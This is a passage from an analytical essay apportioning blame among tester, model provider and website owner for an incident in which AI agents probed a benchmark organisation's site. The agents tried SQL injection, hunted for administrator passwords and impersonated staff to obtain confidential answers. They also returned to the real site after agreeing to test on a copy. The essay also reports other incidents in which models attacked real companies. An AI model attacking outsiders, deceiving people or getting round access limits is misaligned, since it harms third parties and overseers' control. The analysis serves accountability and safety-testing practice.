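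- 23 September: Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, presented evidence that agents had used an outside web security service to get around limits on their internet access. The agents had also tried three times to hack public data providers.
- 30 September: the same group, in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), described two failed hacking attempts by agents that seemed to be looking for publicly available data. The American one was a basic SQL injection.

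Warnings are easy to find once the outcome is known, and none of these cases exactly matches what happened in October. In AISI's test, the task was to hack something and the filters were off. The Hugging Face attack involved a research prototype. Cable and colleagues had to infer what the agents were doing from traces on public websites, and could link only some of the activity to a company. Nobody had reported a released Google model, with its safeguards on, attacking an outside organisation over a mathematics question.

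But foreseeability requires only that a careful tester would have expected this kind of outcome, which here was an attempt to get into a real system that seemed to block the agents from their goal. AISI and Wijk and colleagues had both linked such behaviour to tasks that could not be done honestly. Cable and colleagues had described it in agents looking for ordinary data. The news of 19 September concerned the model family that Trajectory Labs was about to use. Some details were also foreseeable, because published accounts had described fake identities, a shared message board, SQL injection and the use of an outside service to reach blocked pages.

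It is unknown whether anyone at Trajectory Labs had read these accounts. That matters for how harshly to judge the people involved, but less for whether they should have known, because containing agents is part of a tester's job. Even without the accounts, the company's own research question was a reason for concern, yet the company left the agents able to reach a real organisation if they crossed a limit. The first event was foreseeable, even if a tester could reasonably have thought it unlikely with Google's safeguards on.

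### Continuing after the first event

By the next morning the company knew that these agents, running on a released model, would attack this website under these instructions and safeguards. Until then it had to reason from other people's incidents.

In *When the sandbox won't hold*, Ramesh (2026) had reported relevant advice in July from Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois. Alabi said that OpenAI had relied on a single assessment at the start of its test, although a long task can create new risks as it proceeds. He thought each new capability should prompt the tester to reconsider what the model can do, which tools it may use and whether the task should continue.

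Trajectory Labs did reconsider, and moving the test to a copy of the site was a real precaution, which Epoch AI accepted. But the company wrongly assumed that the copy would keep agents off the original. When agents reached the original by its IP address, the company also learned that they would look for ways around a restriction. Twice, it responded by closing the route they had just used.

The later events were therefore more foreseeable than the first, and the company had less excuse for them, but they seem to have been milder. Fetching a page through a reading service is much less serious than hunting for administrators' passwords, and the published accounts report no new impersonation of staff after the first night. If blame depended only on harm, the first night would deserve the most, but the returns to the real site look more careless because the company had direct evidence of the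 danger and an easy remedy.

Trajectory Labs ran its last round in a closed environment and still produced a finding, so it could have moved the agents there on the first morning with little loss. Building the environment may have taken some days, but nothing suggests that the experiment could not have waited.

### The defences

Argon was on public sale, so any customer could have sent the same agents to the same website. This gives Trajectory Labs some defence for the first event. AISI had said that the configurations it tested were not commercially available and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A reader could have taken that as reassurance about released models. But a release shows at most that the provider considers a model acceptable for the uses it expects, and Trajectory Labs was deliberately creating conditions in which the model might fail. Argon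 had also been on general release for under three weeks when the tests stopped, so there was little record of how it behaved.

The task was about mathematics rather than hacking, which is another defence, but an agent that took the request for official answers at face value was looking for private information. Even a more innocent task would not have made the test safe, since agents can cause trouble whenever something blocks them from finishing. Anthropic (2026) describes an autonomous agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer to make him reverse his rejection of its code. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes a volunteer's post of 14 October about agents built on several companies' models, which tried to get past registration and bot checks during public benchmark runs. Those were not hacking tasks either, though the post does not establish that any agent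 succeeded, and it may have come too late to warn Trajectory Labs.

Trajectory Labs no longer seems to accept either defence. It advises using fully closed sandboxes even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity and for publicly released models, though a company can learn from an accident without having been at fault. It is drafting its own standards and points out that the industry has no common one for safety testing. That is only a partial excuse, because AISI had already stated the main principle in August, more than two months before the first event. Good containment, it said, should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries.

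The best defence of using live systems is that a realistic test needs them. A model that recognises a simulation may behave better than it would in the world, making the test falsely reassuring. AISI left the internet open for a similar reason, but this argument is weaker for an alignment evaluation, which tests whether an agent will attempt something forbidden. An attempt against a convincing copy shows that nearly as well as an attempt against the original, and Anthropic looks for such failures under controlled conditions in its research on misaligned agents.

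In October, the agents recognised the copy but still did not behave well. Trajectory Labs could not have known this beforehand, and another model might behave perfectly in an obvious simulation, so closed testing loses some information. A tester who needs that information can ask the owner of a live system to take part. Trajectory Labs admits that it did not obtain Epoch AI's consent before the first event. Asking would have taken an email, though Epoch AI might have refused.

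## What Epoch AI was owed, and whether its own conduct matters

Trajectory Labs could easily have asked Epoch AI before running the test, but that doesn't mean it had to. People and software visit Epoch AI's website all the time without asking.

Permission for research on someone else's system has stricter requirements than permission to visit. The owner agrees beforehand to particular activities, knowing roughly what they involve and what could go wrong, and can withdraw the agreement later. A company that hires outsiders to attack its network usually writes down which machines they may touch, on which dates, and whom to call if something breaks. Some companies publish a standing offer that lets anyone look for flaws under stated rules. Neither press account mentions such an offer from Epoch AI, and these offers commonly forbid deceiving staff.

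Making a website public lets people browse it, but doesn't give them permission to probe it for security flaws. SQL injection is a way of probing for such flaws, and Epoch AI had clearly not agreed to it. Whether the law would call it unauthorised access is a separate question.

Cable and colleagues found agents doing things that fall between reading a page and trying to break in on American government websites, including those of the White House and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents were looking for public data and mostly stopped short of hacking, but they often used the sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. A visitor who breaks a site's policy goes beyond what the owner allows, even if every page is public. So does a visitor who gets past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that website owners use to keep software out. Some of the October agents tried to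 get past one, according to 凤凰网, though perhaps only on the copy of the site.

### Whether Trajectory Labs had to ask

The argument that Trajectory Labs needed Epoch AI's consent before it started the agents is based on the agents' task. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark, so asking agents for its official answers made Epoch AI a likely target. Anyone who deliberately puts another party's system at risk in this way needs the owner's consent.

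The claim about the target holds if it means that Epoch AI was the most likely victim of any attack. Whether an attack was likely at all is less clear, since Trajectory Labs could have believed that Google's safeguards would make attacks rare. But the weaker claim is enough for the argument, because someone who builds a shooting range beside a single house should talk to the people who live there even if stray bullets are rare. Irregular's own tests were different because it did not know that the company name it had invented matched a real domain, so it did not know there was anyone to ask.

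The word "deliberately" is harder to apply. Trajectory Labs deliberately set the task and deliberately left the connection open, but it probably didn't mean to endanger Epoch AI. It would be strange if the company needed consent only for risks it intended, and so could defend itself by saying it intended none. Asking lets the owner refuse or prepare, which is just as useful when the risk is a foreseeable side effect.

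Without "deliberately", however, the principle covers too much. Drivers expose pedestrians to a foreseeable risk every day without asking them. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if the exposure belongs to a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly meets this criterion, because pedestrians also ride in cars and buy goods that arrive by lorry. The October test doesn't meet it, because Trajectory Labs got the findings while Epoch AI bore most of the risk without knowing about it. Epoch AI may benefit a little from better knowledge of how Argon behaves, but so do many people.

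So the principle needs to be narrower. A researcher should get consent when asking is practical and the research exposes an identifiable party to a foreseeable risk that the party has no say in. This version seems right, and it applies to what happened in October.

One objection to requiring consent from every potential victim is that no tester could then give an agent internet access, because the list of people to ask would never end. OpenAI holds some of the FrontierMath answers, and so presumably do the mathematicians who wrote the problems. An agent that failed at Epoch AI might have turned to any of them. I think the objection is correct about open-ended access, but it is a reason to limit access rather than skip asking. A tester can ask the owners of a few systems and block everything else. If Trajectory Labs had cut its agents off from the internet completely, it could have used FrontierMath's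 name without asking anybody.

### Two precedents in computing research

Computing researchers were arguing about bystanders well before there were AI agents. *The Menlo Report*, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012, adapts the principles of medical and behavioural research ethics to research on computers and networks. A typical hard case was the botnet, a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely. A researcher who interferes with a botnet to study it may disrupt thousands of machines whose owners have never heard of the study.

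The Menlo Report, by David Dittrich, Erin Kenneally and their colleagues, sets out four principles: respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. It extends respect for persons to people whom research affects but does not target. Beneficence means weighing the probable harms against the benefits beforehand and reducing the harms. The report also calls for a plan to limit any harm that happens anyway. It is guidance, so it did not settle any dispute and does not by itself bind a private company like Trajectory Labs.

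The extension to bystanders matters here because the subject of the October experiment was a model. A rule that protects only human research subjects would have left Trajectory Labs with nobody to ask, but the Menlo principles required it to consider Epoch AI and its staff.

This case differs from botnet research in two ways. First, the owners of infected computers are numerous and hard to find, which is a recognised reason to proceed without consent when the risk is minimal. Epoch AI was a single organisation with a public website, so that reason didn't apply. Second, a botnet researcher can usually say what the research software will do, but Trajectory Labs could not have told Epoch AI which pages its agents would try or what they would write. It could only have described a range of possible behaviour and offered a way to stop the test. Consent to an agent experiment is therefore less informed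 than consent to most computing research, even when the experimenter is honest.

The second precedent involves actual deception. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, by hiding them in contributions that looked helpful. In August 2020 they used false names to send the project's maintainers a handful of small code changes, most of them deliberately flawed. They planned to warn the maintainers before any flawed change was added. The university's ethics board decided that the study was not research on human subjects.

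The row came in April 2021, when other contributions from the university aroused suspicion. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, blocked all contributions from the university, and developers reviewed more than 400 earlier ones again. The great majority were fine. The university suspended the research, and Wu and Lu withdrew their paper. In May the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board called the episode a breach of trust, although it found that reviewers had caught or ignored all the flawed changes.

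Wu and Lu explained in their apology that they did not ask for consent because maintainers who knew about the study would have been looking out for the flawed code. That reason did not apply to Trajectory Labs, which was studying Argon. Its agents had no way of knowing whether Epoch AI had agreed to anything, so consent would not have spoiled the result.

The Minnesota study was worse in another respect, because Wu and Lu chose to deceive the maintainers, whereas nobody is known to have told the October agents to impersonate anyone. But Wu and Lu knew exactly which changes were flawed and could call a halt, while Trajectory Labs had much less control over what its agents did next. The maintainers' response shows that people who never agreed to take part can have a serious complaint about research that left no flaw in their system. It doesn't prove that the maintainers were right, and blocking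 an entire university penalised people who had nothing to do with the study.

### What the events cost

The largest actual harm to Epoch AI was probably lost staff time. Someone had to notice the traffic, set up the message channel, read what arrived and talk to Trajectory Labs. Someone also had to go through the logs before Epoch AI could report that the agents had reached no private data. If four people lost three days each, the total would be twelve working days, though the true figure could be much higher or lower. The later events would have taken more time.

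The load on Epoch AI's servers matters much less, because the traffic was modest for a public website.

The impersonated employees have a complaint of their own. The agents used their names to ask for information, apparently in messages to their own colleagues. The trick was unlikely to work, because those colleagues were reading a channel meant for AI agents and had good reason to doubt any message supposedly from a person. The same messages could have done real damage if sent to a funder or a mathematician who writes problems for Epoch AI. Most people would object to a company's software using their name to try to obtain confidential material, even if nobody believed it. Epoch AI could have agreed in advance to attacks on its website, but it probably could not have consented to the impersonation on each employee's behalf.

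The most serious potential harm didn't happen. An agent with an administrator's password might have been able to change what Epoch AI published. An agent looking for answers to invented problems could also have found the answers to real ones. Those answers would then have passed through Google's computers, because the model reads everything its tools return. Epoch AI tests Google's models, so even if Google never used the answers, outsiders would have had a reason to doubt every later Gemini score on FrontierMath. Epoch AI would have had to replace the problems, which takes expert mathematicians a long time.

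### Whether the good outcome lowers the blame

None of that happened, which can make it seem that Trajectory Labs did little wrong. Philosophers call this moral luck: how much people are to blame seems to depend on things outside their control. In *Moral Luck* (1979), Thomas Nagel gives the example of a driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. The driver will feel terrible blame if a child runs into the road and is killed because the car can't stop in time, but will have only a minor lapse to regret if no child appears, even though the neglect is the same in both cases.

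Nagel thought that both reactions run deep and that no theory fully reconciles them. In the October case, it helps to separate the carelessness from the damage. If Trajectory Labs had made the same choices but its agents had found a working password in the first hour, it would have had far more to repair and Epoch AI would have been far angrier, but Trajectory Labs would have been no more careless. The fact that no private data was accessed therefore reduces the damage but leaves the blame for carelessness about the same.

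About 40 agents tried for hours and, as far as Epoch AI can tell, got nothing private, so the site may have been well protected and a breach unlikely from the start. That counts in Trajectory Labs' favour only if it had reason to think so beforehand. Neither press account suggests that it had checked the site's security, which it could hardly have done properly without talking to Epoch AI. If strong defences prevented a breach, Epoch AI deserves the credit.

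Some people hold that results affect blame, so that a careless driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who doesn't. They could reasonably blame Trajectory Labs less than they would have after a breach, but they would still have to count the lost staff time and the use of employees' names, because both happened.

### The message channel

Epoch AI's decision to let the agents write to its staff is the part of its conduct most open to question. Someone might say that an organisation invites intruders in when it lets them contact its staff.

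Epoch AI did not consent to the test by opening the channel. On the first night it apparently didn't know who was running the agents or what their task was, and nobody can agree to an experiment without knowing that there is one. The probing had also started before the channel existed. Like a bank employee who keeps a suspected fraudster on the phone, Epoch AI gave the agents permission to send messages, but not to lie or keep looking for passwords.

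The channel inflated the count of messages, and perhaps that of requests, so neither count is a good measure of how much the agents imposed on Epoch AI. It also affects what the experiment can show, because Trajectory Labs had not planned for its agents to have a direct line to the staff of the organisation they were probing. The impersonation is good evidence of what Argon agents may do when someone offers them such a line, but weaker evidence that they would have contacted staff in other ways.

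Website owners can rarely tell who is behind an automated visitor, so asking the visitor is a reasonable thing to try, and here the messages helped staff understand what the agents were after. The obvious alternative was to block the address the traffic came from, which takes minutes. That might have ended the matter, but the agents later got around a block by switching to another address, so Epoch AI might also have lost its best source of information and gained very little. Security teams have long studied intruders by leading them to a honeypot, a decoy system with nothing valuable in it. Epoch AI was more candid than that, since it gave its channel a name that described the channel's purpose.

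Agents under orders never to give up may have seen the channel as a promising new route and stayed longer. It also exposed staff to deceptive messages, which would have been unwise if the staff had not known what they were dealing with. Epoch AI studies AI, so curiosity may well have been part of the motive. I don't think that makes the decision wrong. Someone under attack has to choose quickly with little information, so it would be unfair to demand the best possible response. It would be different if Epoch AI had endangered outsiders or encouraged the agents to attack somebody else, but neither press account suggests anything like that.

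### The agreement on the copy

Epoch AI gave real consent when it agreed the next morning, because by then it was talking to the people who ran the experiment. Its consent covered attacks on the local copy, including ones that would have been outrageous against the original.

Epoch AI's permission did not cover a return to the real site. *The Menlo Report* includes the principle that consent to research for one purpose does not carry over to another, and here the two sides had expressly ruled out the real site. The later contacts were therefore wrong in a way that the first night wasn't, because Trajectory Labs had gone from having no permission to having permission on a condition, which it then broke. Even fetching an ordinary public page through an outside reading service broke the terms, although any other visitor could have read the same page.

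It was up to Trajectory Labs to tell Epoch AI that the agents' machines would still be connected to the internet, because Trajectory Labs controlled the connection. An owner who hears "we will use a copy" can reasonably assume that the agents will be unable to reach the original. Trajectory Labs might reply that Epoch AI knew these agents had attacked its site once and accepted the risk of another attack. Epoch AI's staff do know enough about agents to have seen the danger, and the reply would have some force if Trajectory Labs had explained the connection and Epoch AI had said to go ahead, but neither press account describes such a conversation.

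The copy also created a risk that the agreement should have dealt with, because a weakness that agents find in a close copy may exist in the original too. 凤凰网 describes agents sharing a way past the protections on a deliberately vulnerable version of the site. Nothing suggests that they used it on the real one, and it may not have worked there. Still, it was risky that these agents could practise on a copy, tell one another what worked and then reach the original. Epoch AI should at least have been able to decide how closely the copy could match its real site, and to receive a list of any flaws the agents found.

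### What Trajectory Labs owes now

Trajectory Labs has already given part of what it owes by publishing an account, admitting that it had acted without consent and suspending its tests. It also owes Epoch AI a fuller explanation than the public needs, including the complete instructions and a plain answer about why it thought an open connection was acceptable.

Epoch AI should also have the agents' logs, because its own records don't show what the agents were trying to do or what they passed on to one another. With both sets of records, it could check that the agents reached nothing private and fix any weakness they had noticed. The logs might contain a password or part of the benchmark that left Epoch AI's systems unrecorded. If so, Trajectory Labs should return that material and delete its own copies. Epoch AI is well qualified to read the logs itself, though an outside reviewer would better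 convince people who think the injured party can't be neutral. Redwood Research, the AI safety group that published the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, took no payment from OpenAI for it.

Other testers have done some of the repair work themselves. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agent had left behind and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. It also planned an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. After the July attack, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), OpenAI reported a previously unknown flaw to the maker of the affected software and gave Hugging Face's teams access to its models to help them improve their security. That help is useful, although it also supplies OpenAI's product to the organisation its agents attacked. Epoch AI may find someone's time more useful than access to another model.

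A fair starting point is for Trajectory Labs to offer to pay for Epoch AI's staff time, regardless of what a court would make it pay. Epoch AI did that work because of an experiment it had not agreed to, and the sum is probably modest. Epoch AI could decline, and might prefer to if both organisations care more about making the facts public. The employees whose names the agents used should get an apology addressed to them, since a payment to their employer does nothing for them.

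Trajectory Labs also owes a change in practice. The closed environments it now recommends would have protected Epoch AI, but some researchers will still have good reason to use a live system. The standards it is drafting should require them to get the owner's agreement before the first run and to give the owner a way to stop the test at any hour.

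## What share falls to Google as the model provider

Trajectory Labs decided what its agents should look for and what they could reach, but Google trained the model that wrote to Epoch AI's staff under false names. Google also ran the safeguards active during the experiment and could inspect the account's traffic. Any fault by Google adds to Trajectory Labs' fault and does not replace it, so "share" here does not mean a percentage.

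### What only Google could do

A customer who uses a model through an API can give it instructions, but has little influence over what it does in situations the instructions don't cover. Trajectory Labs says it never told the agents to impersonate anyone. If so, the agents' tendency to respond to pressure by impersonating people came from Google's training, although the customer created the pressure. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, has accepted that training is part of a provider's job. Adkins said an earlier incident highlighted "the importance of training powerful A.I. models to act responsibly", according to McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*.

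The impersonation counts more heavily against Google than anything else the agents did. A database command typed into a website's search box can be legitimate, because the owner may have hired someone to try it. It is much harder to think of a customer who benefits when an agent writes to strangers posing as one of their colleagues without being asked to. Security teams do send staff fake messages as a drill, but they ask the model for those messages, and Google has a separate programme for vetted defenders. Google could therefore train a model not to impersonate people unprompted, and honest users would lose almost nothing.

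Google's filters were another opportunity to stop the agents. Whatever an agent writes, including an attempted SQL injection or a message with a false signature, passes through Google's computers as text before it has any effect elsewhere. But an agent with a command line can write a short program that sends thousands of requests by itself. Google's computers may therefore have processed such a program once and never received most of the 36,411 requests. The model is more likely to have written the 487 messages itself, in which case their text did pass through Google's computers.

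Account monitoring gave Google another chance to notice the agents, but the amount of traffic probably wouldn't have stood out. If each of the 40 agents took 500 steps, and the model read 50,000 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) at each step, the total would be a billion tokens. At the introductory price in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary of Google's announcement on newsroomamerica.com, they would have cost about $2,000, and much less after the 95% discount on text the model had already processed. Many businesses probably spend that in a day. To notice anything, Google's systems would have had to look at what the agents were writing, and do so within three hours to help on the first night.

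### What Google could not choose or see

Google did not set the impossible task, order the agents never to stop or connect them to the internet. It also did not know what Epoch AI had agreed to, which determines whether much of the agents' conduct was acceptable. Epoch AI had agreed to nothing on the first night, but from the next day it had agreed to attacks on a copy of its site. An agent could have typed the same command on both occasions, and a filter on Google's computers would have had little basis for telling the two apart, whereas Trajectory Labs knew which site it had permission to attack. A filter strict enough to stop every attack on the real site might also have stopped the test that Epoch AI had approved.

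Google could add that Trajectory Labs was trying to make the model fail, and that such a failure doesn't show the model is unsafe in ordinary use, just as breaking a sample beam in a load test doesn't show that a building is unsafe.

This reply is only partly convincing. The combination of an impossible task and an order never to stop is rare, but each half is common. People ask agents for documents that don't exist, usually by mistake, and they write "keep going until it's done" because agents sometimes give up early. Because it has so many customers, Google also has to plan for situations that any single customer would consider extremely unlikely. If, to use invented numbers, customers start ten million agent runs a week and one in a million combines the two, the combination occurs ten times a week.

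The argument about permission is stronger, but it mostly defends the filters. It doesn't defend the impersonation, because Epoch AI's agreement to attacks on a copy did not make it acceptable to deceive its employees. It also doesn't fully defend the training, because a model that cannot tell whether it has permission to enter a system can ask or act as though it has none.

### Defect, disclosed limit and misuse

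Whether Google is at fault depends partly on whether one classifies the agents' behaviour as a defect, a disclosed limit or misuse. For example, a car tyre that bursts at an ordinary speed has a defect, meaning that it falls short of what people can reasonably expect of such a product. If the maker has marked the tyre as safe up to 190 kilometres an hour, the maker has disclosed a limit beyond which the tyre may not be reliable. A driver who takes it to 240 is misusing it.

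An event can fall under more than one of these headings. For example, a driver may exceed the limit on a tyre that would have burst anyway. A maker can also disclose a problem that it should have fixed, and labelling the tyre doesn't fix it. The label is also meant only for the buyer. A cyclist hit by a car with a burst tyre never saw the label and could not have acted on it.

Customer misuse, the easiest explanation for Google, is a poor fit for what happened in October. Trajectory Labs was careless about where its agents could go, but it did not set out to attack Epoch AI. Google should also expect, and even welcome, customers testing how its model behaves under pressure. Leaving the connection open was misuse only in the weaker sense that a competent tester should have known the set-up was unsuitable.

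Whether the behaviour is a defect depends on what people can reasonably expect. Nobody can expect a language model never to misbehave, so a fairer standard is what comparable models did at the time. In the AI Security Institute's July test, two of seven models took actions outside the test and five did not, which suggests that a provider's choices make a difference. No such comparison exists for the October task. Argon would look defective if other models did much better, but if they did as badly, the whole generation of models would share the weakness, and Google's main duty would be to warn people about it.

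The impersonation is a defect on either view, or very close to one. People can reasonably expect a commercial model with its safeguards on not to impersonate a real person to get confidential information that its user merely asked it to find. If several companies' models do this, each of those companies has the same defect to fix.

### What the Argon safety report covers

Google knew about this kind of behaviour before October. In its safety report on Argon, Google assesses specification gaming (satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose), cheating and overreach. Overreach naturally describes an agent that goes beyond what its user has authorised, so the term fits the October events well.

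The assessment is part of a long chapter on loss of control, which covers threat models, capability assessments and Argon's alignment. Less than a year earlier, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) described four areas of severe risk, such as cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and added that the company had an "exploratory approach" to misalignment. The fuller treatment is to Google's credit, but it also makes it harder for the company to treat overreach as a surprise.

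A company can study a tendency without warning anyone about it. To give a useful warning, Google would have to tell developers roughly that agents running on Argon may try to enter other people's systems or deceive people when under pressure to finish, and that developers should therefore limit what the agents can reach. Reporting a low average rate of overreach would not be enough, because a developer could not tell from it which tasks are dangerous. The assessment of overreach starts on page 92 of the report. A company whose business is testing agents should read that far, but someone who wants an agent to sort invoices probably won't. To reach that person, Google would have to put the warning in the instructions for building agents.

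If the report contains a warning as specific as that, Trajectory Labs has very little excuse for relying on the safeguards alone. If the report is vaguer, Trajectory Labs could fairly say that Google knew more about the model than it told its customers. Either way, Epoch AI could not have protected itself by reading the report, because it had no idea it would encounter the model.

The safeguards that Google evaluates most directly may also have been meant for a different problem. In the chapter on misuse, Google tests how well they cover requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and how well they withstand jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get a model past its own rules. These tests mostly cover cases where a person wants something harmful and the model should refuse. In October, the person wanted answers to mathematics problems,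 so a check on the request would have found nothing wrong. The attack appeared only in the model's later steps.

Google also lists AI control as a protection, which fits this problem better. AI control is research on limiting the damage a model can do even if it misbehaves, and Google includes monitoring and prevention in it. Such measures could have helped Epoch AI only if they applied to agents run by customers as well as those Google runs itself. Whatever measures were active in October did not prevent three hours of probing and impersonation.

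### Whether Trajectory Labs was an ordinary customer

The evidence suggests that Google did not commission the October test. Tróia (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon tenta invadir site real durante testes de segurança*, describes the tests as independent. Epoch AI writes of a third-party evaluation, though that phrase would also fit a test done for Google by an outside firm. If Google had commissioned the test, it would have had a say in how Trajectory Labs ran it and a duty to supervise it.

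Trajectory Labs was probably an ordinary customer, and the timing gives this a little more support. It seems to have tested Argon after the model's general release, when all it needed from Google was an account. Before that, Google was holding back wider access until it had done more safety and performance testing, according to IBTimes UK's *Gemini 4 Argon Matches GPT-6 Astra on Key Benchmarks* (2026). Google's safety report mentions independent outside testing and work with other third parties, but no published account connects Trajectory Labs with either.

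### What the customer's contract settles

An ordinary customer agrees to Google's standard terms. In the December 2024 version of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google forbids customers to use its models for phishing or malware, for interfering with other people's services, or for impersonating someone to deceive. It also reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, scientific or other reasons. The wording may have changed by October 2026.

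The October agents did several things on that list, but it is less clear that Trajectory Labs did. Google wrote the policy for people who use a model to deceive someone, and Trajectory Labs says it asked for no deception. Google could answer that customers are responsible for whatever their agents send. That is a sensible rule between the two companies, because only the customer can switch its agents off immediately. But it would be odd for Google to blame a customer for breaking a rule against impersonation when the impersonation originated with Google's own model.

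In 2025, Google's terms for the Gemini API also allowed it to keep prompts and responses for 55 days to detect violations. If that limit still applied, the records of a run on 13 October would expire on 7 December unless Google had set them aside. Those records would show what passed through the safeguards and whether anything triggered an alert, so they are probably the best evidence of Google's share of responsibility.

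These terms don't settle what either company owes Epoch AI. Suppose a firm hires out a crane under a contract that makes the builder responsible for all accidents, and the crane drops a beam through a neighbour's roof. The contract may well determine which firm ends up paying. But the neighbour never signed it, so they don't have to accept that the crane firm had no duty to maintain its cables.

Google's general terms for APIs require a business customer to cover Google's costs if the customer's misuse leads to a claim by an outsider. Google needs that promise because the contract doesn't prevent outsiders from making claims against it.

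### How Gemini entered three companies' systems in May

Google had faced a similar problem in May 2026, when a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test by the firm Irregular. Irregular had invented a company name that turned out to match a real domain. The published accounts do not establish that the model was an early version of Argon.

Irregular's scenario was a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest in which the goal is to retrieve a particular piece of information. The model had to help a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company extract data from the company's production database, the one used for live operations. It was supposed to survey the company's systems, find private keys and try to avoid detection. Its instructions gave the fictional company's name and the target's addresses inside Irregular's network.

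Irregular says the models had internet access by mistake. Sabin reports that in one case Gemini guessed passwords for a protected system until it got in. In the other two cases, it found login details in a public repository and used them to enter other protected systems. Google says the model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company.

Other companies' models encountered the same faulty environment, and some behaved worse. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* describes three incidents at Anthropic, whose models had been told they had no internet access. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it. McKay reports that Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking even after it recognised its target was probably real. An OpenAI model compromised a live website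 with the same name as the fictional target.

According to Irregular, such cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run. They are hard to find, especially in records full of attacks the models were supposed to carry out. Because they are so rare, a comparison between Gemini and Claude is based on a handful of runs.

Irregular told the companies in late July, and the public then learned of the incidents in stages:

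- **30 July:** one of Irregular's customers made the first disclosure. The Record's account of the sequence suggests that this was Anthropic.
- **Early August:** OpenAI and Meta had both acknowledged incidents by the end of the month's first week. Asked whether any other clients were affected, Irregular declined to go into details.
- **18 September:** Google confirmed the three entries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), it had not disclosed them until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it.

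### Mistaken identity

Google explained its silence by saying it regarded the May events as a case of mistaken identity rather than misalignment, since the model thought the websites were part of the exercise and stopped when it found out otherwise. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," Adkins said.

This view has considerable merit. Somebody had told the model to attack a company with a certain name, and it attacked a company with that name. Constantin makes a similar point about the Irregular incidents in general, arguing that a model that behaves aggressively in what it takes to be an exercise is following instructions, and that the failure lies in the containment. The model made an error about its target, and perhaps should have checked, but that is different from deliberately attacking an outsider.

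But the explanation has weak points. The instructions had given the model internal addresses for its target, which was some reason to doubt that a site on the open internet was the right one. A shared name also explains the entry into one company much better than the entries into the other two. Google's claim about what the model realised depends on the model's own reasoning, which, as McKay points out, nobody can independently verify. The records can show that the model stopped, though, which matters more than what it realised.

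Google gave two reasons for calling the May conduct appropriate, and neither applies to the October agents. Nobody had asked them to attack anything, so they could not have mistaken Epoch AI for a permitted target, as Gemini apparently did with the namesake. They also did not stop. According to 凤凰网, some recognised that they were looking at a copy and went to find the real site. If stopping in May showed that the model was aligned, the October agents' failure to stop is evidence of misalignment.

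Google could still argue that the October agents suspected they were in a test and thought nobody real was involved. Models do voice such suspicions, and the agents' logs may show some. But the suspicion would be a poor excuse for the agents that went looking for the original after noticing the copy. It would also be risky for a commercial model to act as if nobody real is involved whenever a task seems artificial, because it will sometimes be wrong.

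### Who controlled what in the two cases

In both the May and October tests, agents running on a Gemini model reached a real organisation's website. The tests differ in almost every other way.

| | Irregular, May 2026 | Trajectory Labs, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester's relationship with Google | Supplier; Adkins called it a "training partner" | Probably an ordinary API customer |
| Task | Attack a fictional company | Find official answers to mathematics problems |
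| Connection to the real organisation | Accidental match of names | The task concerned Epoch AI's own benchmark |
| Internet access | Irregular left it on by mistake | Trajectory Labs left it open |
| Google's influence on the set-up | Could settle the rules with Irregular beforehand | None that is publicly known |
| Conduct at the real site | Entered, then stopped, according to Google | Kept probing, and some agents later returned |

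In May, Google was the client as well as the model provider, and its own conduct looks weakest in how the test was set up. A company that pays for a hacking test should find out whether the AI agent can reach the internet. Sabin cites a person familiar with the matter who said that Irregular and the AI companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how tests that typically ran with internet access would work. Irregular now plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's set-up with its customers.

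Google had no comparable way to supervise Trajectory Labs. It could have published rules for agent experiments or offered researchers a closed environment for them, but it doesn't review each customer's network and couldn't do so for everyone who buys access. Its share of the responsibility in October therefore comes almost entirely from the model and the safeguards.

Google's share looks larger because it learned in late July, about eleven weeks before it opened Argon to everyone, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems. Gemini had stopped by itself, but a few good outcomes are thin evidence that the next model would stop too, and an agent that stops only after guessing a password has already acted against an outsider. Google had time to test Argon on tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly, with a convincing outside organisation in reach and no permission to touch it. If it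 ran such tests and they went well, the October failure was harder to foresee and Google is less to blame. If it never ran them, it left Trajectory Labs to find the problem in an experiment that affected Epoch AI.

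## What the law would ask

None of the published accounts of the October events mentions a lawsuit, a prosecution or an official inquiry. Hugging Face contacted law enforcement over the July attack, according to the legal news site Above the Law, but nothing suggests that Epoch AI has done the same. Legal action could still emerge, because an inquiry can stay confidential for months and the main federal statute gives a victim two years to sue. This section applies American federal law to the reported facts and, where state law matters, California's, because Google has its headquarters there. A real case might fall under another state's law.

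### Whose access it was, and whether it was authorised

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main American law against hacking. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Other offences cover fraud and damage.

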